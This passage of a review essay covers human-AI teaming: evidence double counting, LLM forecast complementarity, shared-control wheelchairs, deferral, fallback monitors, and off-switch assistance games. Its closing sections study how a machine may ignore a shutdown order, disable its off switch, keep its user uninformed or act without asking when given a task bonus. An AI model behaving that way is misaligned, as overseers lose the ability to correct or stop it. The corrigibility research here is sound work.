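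The paper's formula for the best achievable accuracy is also wrong. The rule it describes picks one of the two members' answers, so it fails whenever both are wrong. If each member is 80% accurate and their errors are uncorrelated, the rule cannot exceed 96%, but the formula gives 97.7%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 88% and the formula gives 93.9%. Adding two independent signals that are each 80% accurate would achieve about 88%.

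Guo and colleagues' image classification data do fit the general lesson that shared errors limit the gain. The 2,153 pairs below their threshold gained 4.2 points on average, and the 1,847 above it gained 0.3, which could be chance. But the counts are puzzling, because they total 4,000, and pairing each of the 145 participants once with each of the 20 models would give only 2,900. The paper also uses a formula for the probability that both members are wrong, which is sound and needs no threshold.

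### When the person counts shared evidence twice

When the answer is a number, a pair can beat both of its members on a single case. If a doctor estimates 90 for a quantity that is really 100, and the machine estimates 110, their average is exactly right. But if the machine's estimate is based partly on a blood test the doctor has already read, she may treat the estimate as independent and so count the test twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows when this mistake outweighs the benefit of the machine's advice.

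Their model uses precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, so more precise evidence scatters less around the truth. It has four parameters:

- τ<sub>0</sub> is the precision of what everyone knows before looking at the case.
- τ<sub>H</sub> is the precision of the person's own evidence.
- τ<sub>A</sub> is the precision of the machine's evidence.
- λ, the overlap, is the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. It cannot exceed 1, or τ<sub>H</sub>/τ<sub>A</sub> if that is smaller, because the person cannot share more evidence than she has.

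The loss is the average squared error of the final estimate. It is 1/(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>) for the person alone and 1/(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>) for the machine alone. A person who ignores the overlap weights each source by its precision, as she should if they were independent. Writing T for τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>, her loss with the machine's help is

1/T + 2λτ<sub>A</sub>/T²

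If the prior precision is 1 and the person and the machine each have a precision of 4, each has a loss of 1/5, or 0.20, when working alone. The table compares a person who allows for the overlap in evidence with one who counts the shared evidence twice.

| Overlap | Loss if she allows for the overlap | Loss if she counts twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| 0.9 | 0.192 | 0.200 |
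| 1 | 0.200 | 0.210 |

The benefit disappears mostly because the machine has less to add, but only double counting can make the person worse off than she was alone. At full overlap in this example, the machine repeats what she already knows. She should move four-fifths of the way from her prior expectation to the evidence, but she moves eight-ninths of the way because she thinks she has two sources.

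For a person who counts twice, Amin and colleagues derive these conditions:

- *Help.* If the overlap is below one half, the machine's advice makes her better off than she would be alone, however imprecise the machine is. Above one half, it helps only if τ<sub>A</sub> > (2λ − 1)(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>).
- *Harm.* If the overlap is above one half and τ<sub>A</sub> is below that limit, she does better without the advice.
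- *Automation.* The machine alone does better than the pair if 2λτ<sub>A</sub>(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>) > τ<sub>H</sub>(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>). It is the best choice of all if it also beats the person, which requires τ<sub>A</sub> > τ<sub>H</sub>.

Suppose the overlap is 0.8, the prior precision is still 1, and the person's is still 4. A machine with a precision below 3 makes her worse off. The pair beats both members if the machine's precision is between 3 and about 4.4, and above that the machine should work alone. The pair can beat both members at some level of machine precision only if the overlap is below 1/2 + τ<sub>H</sub>/[2(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>)], which is 0.9 here.

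Amin and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently good machine will eventually do better alone than the pair if people never learn to use its advice properly. In the model, this holds for any overlap above zero, but only because the person double counts the overlap. A person who allows for it never does worse with the machine's advice than either member would alone.

A machine that has evidence the person lacks can help more than its accuracy alone would suggest. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If their evidence is independent, flags from both raise the chance to 83%, which may justify treatment when one flag would not.

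Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training machines to predict what people miss. They report no experiments, and anyone applying their conditions to a real hospital must first measure the overlap there. They argue that the overlap should stay roughly constant as machines improve, if new machines draw on the same pool of evidence. A new sensor or a change in what doctors look at could alter it.

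### What it takes to guarantee a gain in advance

Even someone who combines evidence perfectly may not know how good the machine is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* considers a forecaster who can easily compare the machine's forecasts with her own but has few outcomes to check them against. She wants a way of using the machine that will improve her forecasts on average, whatever the machine's true quality within the range she thinks possible. The baseline is the forecaster alone, so the guarantee is of strict improvement over the person, not complementarity as defined here.

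If she knew exactly how the machine's forecasts related to the outcomes, any new information in them would help her. Without that knowledge, two conditions are enough. The machine's forecasts must vary with the outcomes by at least some minimum amount, δ, and its errors must not be positively correlated with hers. If they might be, let γ be the largest covariance between the errors (their correlation before scaling) that she thinks possible. In the paper's basic model, where all errors follow a normal distribution, she can safely give the machine's forecast positive weight only if

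γ < δ × (the share of variation in outcomes that her own forecasts leave unexplained)

A forecaster who explains half the variation can accept a γ of up to half of δ, while one who explains 90% can accept only up to a tenth of δ. Better forecasters can tolerate less shared error, so an expert may have to ignore a machine that a novice could safely use.

The study then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on two benchmarks. ForecastBench contains questions drawn from prediction markets and from series of data over time, and the study used 7,383 human forecasts from it. The other benchmark asks for the effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments from a program called TESS. Errors were positively correlated on both, so the researchers tried prompts designed to make the models err differently:

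| Prompt | Error correlation, ForecastBench | Error correlation, TESS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Predict and correct human errors | 0.995 | 0.175 |
| Reason as a contrarian | 0.498 | −0.338 |
| Depart from its own first reasoning | 0.966 | 0.213 |

Two more prompts, which the researchers could try only on ForecastBench, left the correlation above 0.96. Only the contrarian prompt made much difference, and it produced a negative correlation only on TESS. Asking a model to correct human errors made the correlation on ForecastBench slightly worse. The paper concludes that prompting is unreliable and that developers may have to train models specifically to add what people lack.

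Some of the correlation on ForecastBench may come from the questions themselves, and no prompt can remove that part. If outcomes count as 0 or 1, two forecasters who both give an uncertain event a 50% chance will both be off by 0.5 in the same direction, even if they reasoned differently.

The gains were correspondingly small. On ForecastBench, the best combination reduced the mean squared error of the human forecasts, after statistical recalibration, from 0.154 to 0.153. On TESS, the contrarian prompt reduced the error from 0.00524 to 0.00490, or about 6%, compared with 3% for the ordinary prompt. But the contrarian prompt made the model's forecasts on TESS less accurate when used alone, raising their error from 0.0285 to 0.0351. Someone choosing between the prompts by testing only the model would therefore have picked the ordinary one, which helped the forecasters less.

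## Combining the two decisions without doing worse than the better one

A forecaster can take her time over a machine's number before she settles on her own. A person and a machine that steer the same wheelchair need a single movement from moment to moment, so an engineer must decide in advance how the wheelchair will combine their commands. Three ways are common:

- *Weighted averaging*, which roboticists call linear blending, mixes the two commands into one.
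- *Switching* gives either the person or the machine full control at any one time, as commercial autopilots do.
- *Deferral* uses a rule learned from past cases to send each new case to the person or the machine. It suits separate decisions, such as diagnoses, better than continuous steering.

### Two safe commands, one crash

At time t, let u<sub>H</sub>(t) be the person's command and u<sub>M</sub>(t) the machine's. Averaging sends the motors

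u(t) = K<sub>H</sub>u<sub>H</sub>(t) + K<sub>M</sub>u<sub>M</sub>(t), where K<sub>H</sub> + K<sub>M</sub> = 1

The weights sum to one, so the engineer chooses only one number, which can change from moment to moment. Engineers have based it on factors such as the person's reliability, the machine's confidence in its path and the distance to the nearest obstacle. Switching is the special case in which each weight is always 0 or 1.

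Suppose, to put invented distances on Trautman's left-and-right example, that a wheelchair is heading for a pillar and its center must pass at least 1 meter to either side of the pillar's center. The person steers for a point 1.5 meters to the left of the pillar's center, and the machine for a point 1.5 meters to the right. With equal weights, the wheelchair aims for 0.5 × (−1.5) + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0, the middle of the pillar. It hits the pillar whenever the person's weight, K<sub>H</sub>, is between one-sixth and five-sixths. Outside that range, either the person or the machine has so much control that the other has little influence.

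Neither the person nor the machine has made a mistake, and either would have passed the pillar safely alone. The crash happens because the safe routes pass on either side of the pillar, and averaging a route from each side can produce one that hits it. Trautman therefore argues that this failure would persist even if the machine knew the person's intention perfectly. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, attribute the problem to combining the two decisions without evaluating the movement that the robot will make.

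A good forecast of where the wheelchair might go is multimodal, meaning it has several separate peaks, here one to the left of the pillar and one to the right, with almost nothing in between. Averaging takes a single command each from the person and the machine and discards the rest of the forecast. This does no harm in an open corridor, where the forecast has only one peak. Trautman proved in his 2015 paper on assistive planning that a weighted average is the most probable compromise if a single bell curve describes the machine's preferred path and the person means her command literally.

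Several peaks can also come from the person. If an operator is distracted, or her radio link drops half her commands, the machine is left with several plausible guesses about where she wants to go. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a paper on robot navigation, still calls coordinating with such multimodal behavior the main challenge in planning for shared control.

A collision guard, the obvious fix, ignores any human command that the machine classifies as unsafe. It can therefore block useful commands as well as harmful ones. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) illustrates this with two thought experiments. In the first, a driver looks up from her phone, wrongly believes that her car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel. Switching would give her full control and averaging would follow part of the swerve, but a guard keeps the car on course. In the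 second, a driver waiting to join heavy traffic makes eye contact with someone who will let her in. Her car classifies every gap as unsafe, so the guard blocks her command and the car stays where it is.

### One model of the person, the machine and their surroundings

Trautman's alternative is to combine the forecasts before choosing a movement. In 2017 he called the method interacting random trajectories, a trajectory being a path over time. (His other papers call it probabilistic or generalized shared control.) It repeats four steps:

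1. From the person's commands so far, estimate how probable it is that she intends each possible path, h.
2. From the sensors, estimate how probable each combination of a machine path, r, and movements of surrounding people and objects, s, would be. Paths that lead to a collision get a probability near zero.
3. Multiply these probabilities by an agreement factor, ψ(h, r), which is largest when the person's path and the machine's coincide and shrinks rapidly as they move apart.
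4. Find the combination with the highest result, carry out the next step of its machine path, and start again when new data arrive.

In symbols, the method maximizes

p(h, r, s | data) ∝ ψ(h, r) × p(h | person's commands) × p(r, s | sensor data)

Suppose the machine gives a weight of 0.6 to passing the pillar on the right and 0.4 to passing it on the left, while the person is clearly steering left. If the agreement factor reduces the score of a path 3 meters from hers to about 1% of what it would otherwise be, the right scores roughly 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and the left scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the wheelchair goes left. If she steered straight at the pillar, both sides would be equally far from her path, and the machine's higher weight for the right would take the wheelchair that way.

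The number of combinations could grow quickly, since a person with two plausible routes and a machine with five make ten pairs. Trautman (2017), in *Breaking the Human-Robot Deadlock*, reports that the number of pairs with enough weight to be worth calculating is only the number of routes in the shorter list, which would be two here.

In his two driving examples, the car ignores the startled driver because none of the machine's possible paths crosses into oncoming traffic. It follows the driver who wants to merge because the machine has kept a path through the gap as an improbable option, and her command makes that option the best one. The method handles both cases without a separate guard, but it limits the driver's control. She can direct the car onto an unlikely path, but not onto one that the machine has ruled out. If the machine misclassifies a plastic bag as a boulder, she may be unable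 to drive over it, so she has no dependable override.

### What the proofs and the simulator show

Under the 2015 theorem, averaging is suboptimal for safety, efficiency and agreement between the person and the machine if either forecast has several peaks, unless their preferred paths happen to lie close together. "Optimal" here means having the highest joint probability, which is what Trautman's method maximizes, so his method is optimal almost by definition. Whether the most probable combination also leads to fewer collisions depends on how well the probabilities describe real people and crowds.

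Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues, in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, tested a practical version of the method in a simulator. They analyzed data from ten able-bodied people who drove a virtual wheelchair through tight corridors and a narrow doorway. Participants used a joystick, a set of switches worked with the head, and a switch worked by sipping and puffing air. The average numbers of collisions with the two harder interfaces were:

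| Interface | No assistance | Averaging | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sip-and-puff switch | 29.0 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| Head switches | 8.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Both kinds of assistance reduced collisions significantly with these interfaces, but neither improved driving significantly with the joystick. The joint model did better with the sip-and-puff switch and averaging did better with the head switches, but Ezeh and colleagues judged the two similar overall. One likely reason is that their version of averaging gave the machine nearly all the control near obstacles, so it behaved much like switching where an even mixture would be dangerous.

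The joint model still had collisions, which Ezeh and colleagues attribute to an obstacle map too coarse for the tightest spaces. They never let the wheelchair drive the course by itself, so their comparison can show a net benefit in collisions over the person alone, but not whether the pair met the lower-bound condition.

Trautman demands a bound that holds however inaccurate the machine's model of the person is, but his earlier work gives a reason to doubt that his method can meet this demand. Trautman (2015) warns in *A Unified Approach to 3 Basic Challenges in Shared Autonomy* that performance depends strongly on how faithfully the model interprets human commands. An overconfident model gives too much weight to mistaken commands, and an underconfident one may produce a robot that doesn't follow orders.

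The pillar example shows how an overconfident model can break the bound. Suppose the person had no preference between the two sides, her hand slipped to the left, and the route on the right is faster. The method still goes left because it treats the slip as a clear intention. The machine alone would have gone right, so the pair does worse than its better member. This can happen because the agreement factor lets the wheelchair accept a slightly worse route to follow her apparent preference, which helps if she wants to go left but otherwise only makes the route worse.

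### Why honest probabilities are not enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that having the person and the machine each report how sure they are does not guarantee that the combined decision will be at least as good as the better of the two, even if both reports are honest.

Peng and colleagues' theorem concerns yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is ill. Each member gives a calibrated probability, meaning that of all the patients to whom a member gives a 75% chance of illness, 75% are ill. A fixed rule turns the members' probabilities into one answer, and accuracy is the share of answers that are right. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the *least* accurate member, for any population of patients and any calibrated members. The lower-bound condition is much more demanding because it compares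 the pair with the better member.

The theorem states that a reliable rule must always follow the same member, except when another member is certain, giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If the member it normally follows gives a probability of exactly 50%, the rule must always use the same default answer. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the more confident member are therefore all unreliable.

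The proof shows how to construct counterexamples, such as this one with 18 patients. The pair averages the two probabilities and answers "ill" if the average is above 50%. Here, 33% means exactly one-third.

| Patients | Truth | Person's probability of illness | Machine's probability of illness | Average | Pair's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | healthy | 75% | 33% | 54% | ill (wrong) |
| 6 | ill | 75% | 100% | 88% | ill |
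| 1 | ill | 100% | 33% | 67% | ill |
| 2 | healthy | 33% | 75% | 54% | ill (wrong) |
| 6 | ill | 100% | 75% | 88% | ill |
| 1 | ill | 33% | 100% | 67% | ill |

Both members are calibrated. The person gives eight patients a 75% probability of being ill, and six of them are. She gives three patients a probability of one-third, and one of them is ill. She is certain that another seven are ill, and all seven are. The same counts hold for the machine. Working alone, each member makes three mistakes, calling two healthy patients ill and one ill patient healthy. The pair makes four mistakes by averaging, and would make the same four by following whoever is more confident.

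A doctor who studied past patients would notice that when one member gives 75% and the other gives one-third, the patient is always healthy. The pair could then get all 18 right. But the doctor couldn't learn this from the probabilities alone. In another hospital with equally well-calibrated members, the same combination could mean that the patient is always ill, and the doctor's rule would do worse than either member alone. In the recipe's example with 20 patients, that rule makes six mistakes and each member alone makes four.

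Peng and colleagues conclude that a designer needs to know how the members behave jointly, and can learn this from records of their past predictions and the outcomes. Assuming that the members' predictions are independent would also help, but nobody can guarantee independence for a person and a machine, whose errors are often correlated.

The exception for certainty allows one form of collaboration without such records, in which one member makes the decisions and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. If a calibrated member is certain, no further information can change the answer. A confidence of 95% isn't enough, because a member who is right 95% of the time overall may be wrong much more often when the other disagrees. In practice, a member can feel certain and still be wrong, as the startled driver was.

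Even this arrangement guarantees only that the pair does no worse than the member in charge. Suppose the machine makes the decisions and is right 80% of the time, while the person would be right 90% of the time but is never certain. The pair is then right 80% of the time. To meet the lower-bound condition, the designer must also know who is better overall and put that member in charge.

The theorem covers only fixed rules. Tossing a coin in each case to decide whom to follow gives, on average, an accuracy halfway between the two members', which is never below the worse one. But it is below the better one whenever the two differ, so tossing a coin does not help meet the lower-bound condition. The theorem also depends on measuring performance by the number of right answers. If the measure is instead the squared error of the probabilities, averaging the two members' probabilities never does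 worse than the worse member. Peng and colleagues leave open questions with more than two possible answers.

The theorem is about yes-or-no questions, and steering isn't one, so it doesn't refute Trautman directly. With his joint model, he tries to supply the kind of information that Peng and colleagues find necessary. But if the floor must hold however wrong the model of the person is, the designer can't rely on that information. When the person and the machine disagree and nothing indicates who is right, any rule that favors one of them will do worse than the other in some situations.

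### Sending each case to whoever handles it better

Deferral uses records of past cases to find where each member is stronger. In principle it meets the lower-bound condition easily. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) points out that a person who delegates optimally does at least as well as either member alone, because she could delegate every case or none, and she departs from those options only for categories of cases where doing so helps.

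Delegating optimally requires her to recognize the category in time and to know who handles it better. The hospital triage example, in which the nurse is 20 points more accurate than the machine in rare cases (a tenth of the total) and 4 points less accurate in ordinary ones, shows what happens when recognition is imperfect. Suppose a program sends a share *s* of the rare cases to the nurse, which is correct, and also sends her a share *f* of the ordinary ones by mistake. If these mistakes are unrelated to how hard a case is, the overall accuracy in percent is

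92.4 + 2s − 3.6f

The machine alone scores 92.4% and is the better member, so the pair meets the lower-bound condition only if *s* is at least 1.8 times *f*. A program that catches 70% of rare cases and misdirects 20% of ordinary ones raises the pair's score to 93.1%. If it catches only 30% of rare cases and still misdirects 20% of ordinary ones, the pair scores 92.3%, just below the machine alone. A mistake in an ordinary case lowers the score less than a mistake in a rare one, but ordinary cases are nine times as common.

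To check this in advance, the hospital needs past cases with the nurse's unaided answer, the machine's answer and the right answer. These are harder to collect once the system is running, because the hospital may see only the result of the decision it acted on. Researchers call such partial records *bandit feedback*. *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (2021) trained a routing program along with the model it could defer to. In one test it reports, the human-machine team's advantage shrank as the model became stronger.

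A cautious hospital could start by giving every case to the human or the machine, whichever is better overall. It would then move a category of cases to the other only after new data showed, at a chosen level of confidence, that the other does better in that category. With about that confidence, the combination would then do at least as well as the better of the two alone, if future patients resemble past ones and the hospital corrects for the number of categories it tests.

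The best machine to delegate to may not be the best machine to use alone. A machine that receives only the cases a person finds hard can specialize in them, even if this makes it worse at the rest. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* shows that a person who delegates optimally to such a machine does at least as well as she would with the machine that is best alone. The person and machine together should still be compared with the machine that is best alone, because the specialized machine would be too easy to beat on its own.

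Something like deferral is also possible for continuous control. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* argues that a machine co-pilot that acts at every moment may harm performance, and that it should intervene selectively. An engineer could have software score the person's command, the machine's command and any mixture of them, then carry out whichever scores highest. At the pillar, the equal mixture would score badly, so the software would reject it. If every score is within ε of the true value, the chosen movement is at most 2ε worse than the best candidate, because its score could be too high by ε and the best candidate's too low by ε. However, the scores have to include each movement's consequences for the rest of the journey, and small errors can add up over thousands of steps.

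Such scores also depend on what the person is trying to do. Javdani and colleagues' method chooses the movement with the lowest expected remaining cost, averaged over all the goals she might have. In one of their experiments, a robot arm helped people spear a bite of food they had chosen but not named. An older system, which waited until it was confident of the goal, helped only 31% of the time. The new method turned the fork to the right angle and moved it towards all the bites at once. People finished faster, used the joystick less and preferred it to the older system. In a simpler grasping task, people also finished faster with the new method but showed no clear preference. The method assumes that the person has a fixed goal and doesn't change her actions in response to the robot's help.

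### Falling back on a simple controller

Even if engineers can't guarantee that the pair will match its better member in every respect, they may still be able to guarantee one important property. The usual design has a complicated main controller, which can include the person, and a simple fallback controller whose behavior engineers can verify. A monitor watches the vehicle and switches to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent an accident. This is often called a Simplex architecture.

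Suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback only brakes, at 5 meters per second squared. The monitor checks the distance every tenth of a second, and in the worst case the main controller accelerates at 3 meters per second squared between checks. The car could then cover 2.0 meters and reach 20.3 meters per second before braking starts, and it would need another 20.3² ÷ (2 × 5) = 41.2 meters to stop. If the monitor always switches while the obstacle is more than 43.2 meters away, the car will stop in time.

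This calculation contains no model of the driver. It holds whether she is alert, asleep or startled, and whether or not the main controller interprets her correctly. For this one kind of collision, the design achieves the independence that Trautman asked for, and a pair that never has such collisions can't have more of them than either member alone. The engineer does need to know how well the brakes work and the range of the sensors. On ice, where the car might slow by only 2 meters per second squared, it would need about 105 meters to stop, and a monitor set for 43.2 meters would switch far too late.

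The guarantee also covers only avoiding the obstacle. A car that brakes whenever its monitor is uncertain may take longer to finish a journey than the driver would alone, or stay stuck at a junction where she had seen a gap in traffic. The pair can therefore still be slower than its better member. Letting her override the fallback would solve that problem, but the guarantee would end once she did. If she can't override it, a faulty sensor that detects an obstacle on an empty road can stop the car and keep it there.

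## Proving benefit when the machine does not know what the person wants

A fallback controller that only brakes needs no information about the driver's wishes, because nobody wants to hit an obstacle. Other decisions depend on what the person wants. Suppose a household robot is clearing a shelf and finds a bundle of old letters. One owner would be glad to have them thrown away and another would be heartbroken, and the robot can't tell from the letters which kind of owner it has.

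An assistance game describes this situation mathematically. Its two players, a person and a machine, share one payoff, which is how good the outcome is for the person. She knows her preferences, while the machine starts with probabilities for what they might be and revises these as it observes her behavior. Researchers first called the model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. "Inverse" refers to working out a goal from someone's behavior, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out how to behave from a known goal.

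### Act, switch off or wait

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyzed the simplest case. The machine has one action in mind, which is worth U to the person. She knows U and the machine doesn't. The machine has three options:

- *Act* at once, without giving her a chance to object. The result is worth U.
- *Switch itself off*. The result is worth 0.
- *Wait*. The machine tells her what it proposes, and she either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

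Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that throwing out the letters is worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, a rational owner lets it continue only if she wants the letters gone, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

With a rational person, waiting is never the worse choice, whatever the numbers. She allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so the result is max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. This is never less than U and never less than 0. Averaging over all the values of U that the machine considers possible gives

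E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for expected value. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better. Waiting is strictly better if the machine gives some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad.

The advantage of waiting depends on what the machine would otherwise have done. If it would have acted, the advantage is the expected harm that the person prevents by stopping it, which is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for the letters. If it would have switched itself off, the advantage is the expected benefit that she preserves by letting it act.

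Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. The owner's choice reveals whether U is positive or negative, and this information is worth 4 to the robot. It has value only because her choice depends on U. If lightning hit the off switch half the time, regardless of what she wanted, waiting would be worth only 1.

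### Better off than what

The proof supports both theorems that Russell listed for this model in 2019, one on the off switch and one on benefit. The person's benefit is relative to an outcome worth 0. If she would also have that outcome without the machine, the benefit theorem establishes net benefit. If she is also perfectly rational, she is no worse off in any single case, because max(U, 0) is never negative, so there is no counterfactual harm.

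The other baseline is the machine deciding alone, which is worth 2 in the example. If the owner would never have sorted the shelf without the robot, her own baseline is 0, and together they achieve 6. This is a very simple case of complementarity, which combines the robot's labor with her knowledge of what she wants.

These comparisons change if switching the machine off isn't the same as never having had it. An owner who could easily have thrown out the letters herself would have had nearly 6 without the robot. One who paid a lot for it, or who has to switch it off halfway through emptying the shelf, may end up below 0. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, state the baseline explicitly. In their main example, a machine proposes a new risotto recipe, and switching it off leaves the cook with the best recipe she already knows.

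### A person who makes mistakes

Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, whether she wants the letters gone or not. Waiting is now worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4. With an error rate of *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*.

| Owner's error rate | Acting at once | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 6 |
| 20% | 2 | 4 |
| 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |

When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, a robot should wait for a person's decision only if the person errs less often than the robot would by acting on its own. If the robot has a 40% chance of being wrong, it does better for its owner by acting without asking once her error rate exceeds 40%. A robot that is 99% sure should wait only for an owner who errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible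 to show the child a big red off switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the calculation to any set of probabilities and any error rates, including people who err more in one direction than the other. The theorem's printed formula has a slip, but the proof shows that waiting is better than acting if the harm the person stops is greater than the benefit she blocks by mistake. The robot should still ask an overcautious owner who refuses all the bad proposals and half the good ones, because she stops a harm of 4 and blocks a benefit of 3. It should not ask an owner who refuses 90% of proposals at random, because she stops a harm of 3.6 and blocks a benefit of 5.4.

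People probably err more often when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this by a person who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−U/β</sup>), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718… and a larger β means more mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly when a machine should wait for such a person. If its estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives when

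|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, β can be as high as 4. A person with that β would allow an action worth +4 only 73% of the time. If the machine learns more and its standard deviation halves to 2, the maximum β falls to a quarter of its earlier value, or 1, and the person would have to allow the same action 98% of the time.

Agrawal and colleagues also show that a result for one machine may not hold for several. Two machines that would each wait when alone also wait together if the value of both acting is the sum of the values of each acting separately. When the actions interact so that the values don't add in this way, one machine may do better, by its own estimates, to act without asking.

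Benavoli and colleagues had the machine learn the person's tastes from her stated preferences before it chose. They found four cases:

| | Machine certain of her preferences | Machine uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person rational | Waiting ties for best | Waiting is best |
| Person makes mistakes | Waiting is never best | Depends on the numbers |

Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine saw 30 preferences, some mistaken, and estimated the person's tastes by one of four methods. One method kept only the single most probable estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, and a machine using it never deferred to the person. The other three kept a range of estimates, and machines using them sometimes deferred. The researchers conclude that designers should avoid models with no measure of uncertainty. Their proofs assume that the person and the machine both know the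 probability distribution that the person's tastes are drawn from, which they admit is unlikely in practice.

### When asking has a price

In the off-switch game, waiting carries no penalty. In the letters example, waiting has an advantage of 4 if the owner never errs and 2 if she errs 20% of the time. If the penalty for interrupting her is larger than this advantage, the robot should act without asking. A machine that is certain what she wants learns nothing from her answer, so even a tiny penalty makes asking a bad choice. Benavoli and colleagues proved that this is true even if she is perfectly rational, and they advise people who value the off switch not to penalize a machine for communicating with them.

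In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) consider what happens when the game lasts for many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one that lowers the person's payoff by 1 each time and one that raises it by 1. The machine proposes the bad action and she tells it to switch off. In a one-round game, it should comply. With 99 rounds left, it can do more for her by staying on, doing nothing this round and proposing the other action next, so it ignores her order.

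The conflict arises because "off" is her only way to refuse. Freedman and Gleave restore obedience by adding a third answer, which tells the machine to drop the proposal but stay on. If she is rational and still chooses "off", the machine has no reason to expect anything better from the remaining rounds.

That condition is harder to meet in a longer game. The person will make more mistakes when judging a plan with many steps, so the machine will have less reason to defer to her. The machine could instead propose one small step at a time, but then it would have to ask constantly. Freedman and Gleave imagine a robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up each mug or rinses each plate. They expect the best compromise to include some actions that the machine takes without asking.

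The machine also has an incentive to disable the switch if it can learn about the person's preferences another way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it might then disable the switch, gather the information, and decide for itself whether to act.

### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows exactly what the proposed action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a machine has some code for deleting files, and running it has these values for the user:

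| User's computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. The user knows which version she has and the machine knows which code it has, but neither can tell the other. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the machine always asks, a user with version 1.0 faces an average of −1 and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 faces an average of +2 and agrees. The expected value is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The machine does best by running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code. A user who knows this strategy can infer from the question that the code is modern, so she agrees only if she has version 2.0. The expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

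Even with a shared goal, correct probabilities, no penalty for asking questions and a perfectly rational user, the machine does best if it sometimes acts without asking her. Both strategies give a net benefit over not running the code. If the machine could also tell her which code it had, she would run only the two good combinations, so the value would be 2 and the machine could ask every time.

Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that she knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. They show this with a variant in which the operating system has three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the machine's best strategy is always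 to defer, and the expected value is 1. When she can see both digits, its best strategy is to run one of the two kinds of code without deferring, and the expected value rises to 4/3.

Better information never lowers the best value that a person and a machine can achieve together, but people may not use it optimally. If the user ignores what the machine's question implies about the code, giving her more information can leave her worse off. A machine might then have an incentive to keep her less informed.

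### A wrong goal or wrong probabilities

The argument for waiting also requires the machine to have the same goal as the person. Suppose the robot's maker gives it a bonus of 12 for every completed task. Throwing out the letters then counts as 22 if the owner wants them gone and 2 if she doesn't. Both figures are positive, so the robot acts without asking, and her expected result is 2 instead of 6. If there were instead a 60% chance that she wanted to keep the letters, the robot would still act and she would lose 2 on average. A bonus below 10 wouldn't have this effect with a rational owner, because throwing out letters she wanted would still count as a loss.

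Wrong probabilities can do similar damage even if the goal is right. Suppose the robot estimates a 5% chance that the owner wants to keep the letters, when the real chance is 60%. It also knows that she errs 10% of the time. It acts without asking, because her error rate is above its limit of 5%. She loses 2 on average, whereas a robot that asked would have gained her 0.4 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 10 = 3. If the robot knew that she never erred, it would still have a reason to ask, and the same bad estimate would do no harm.

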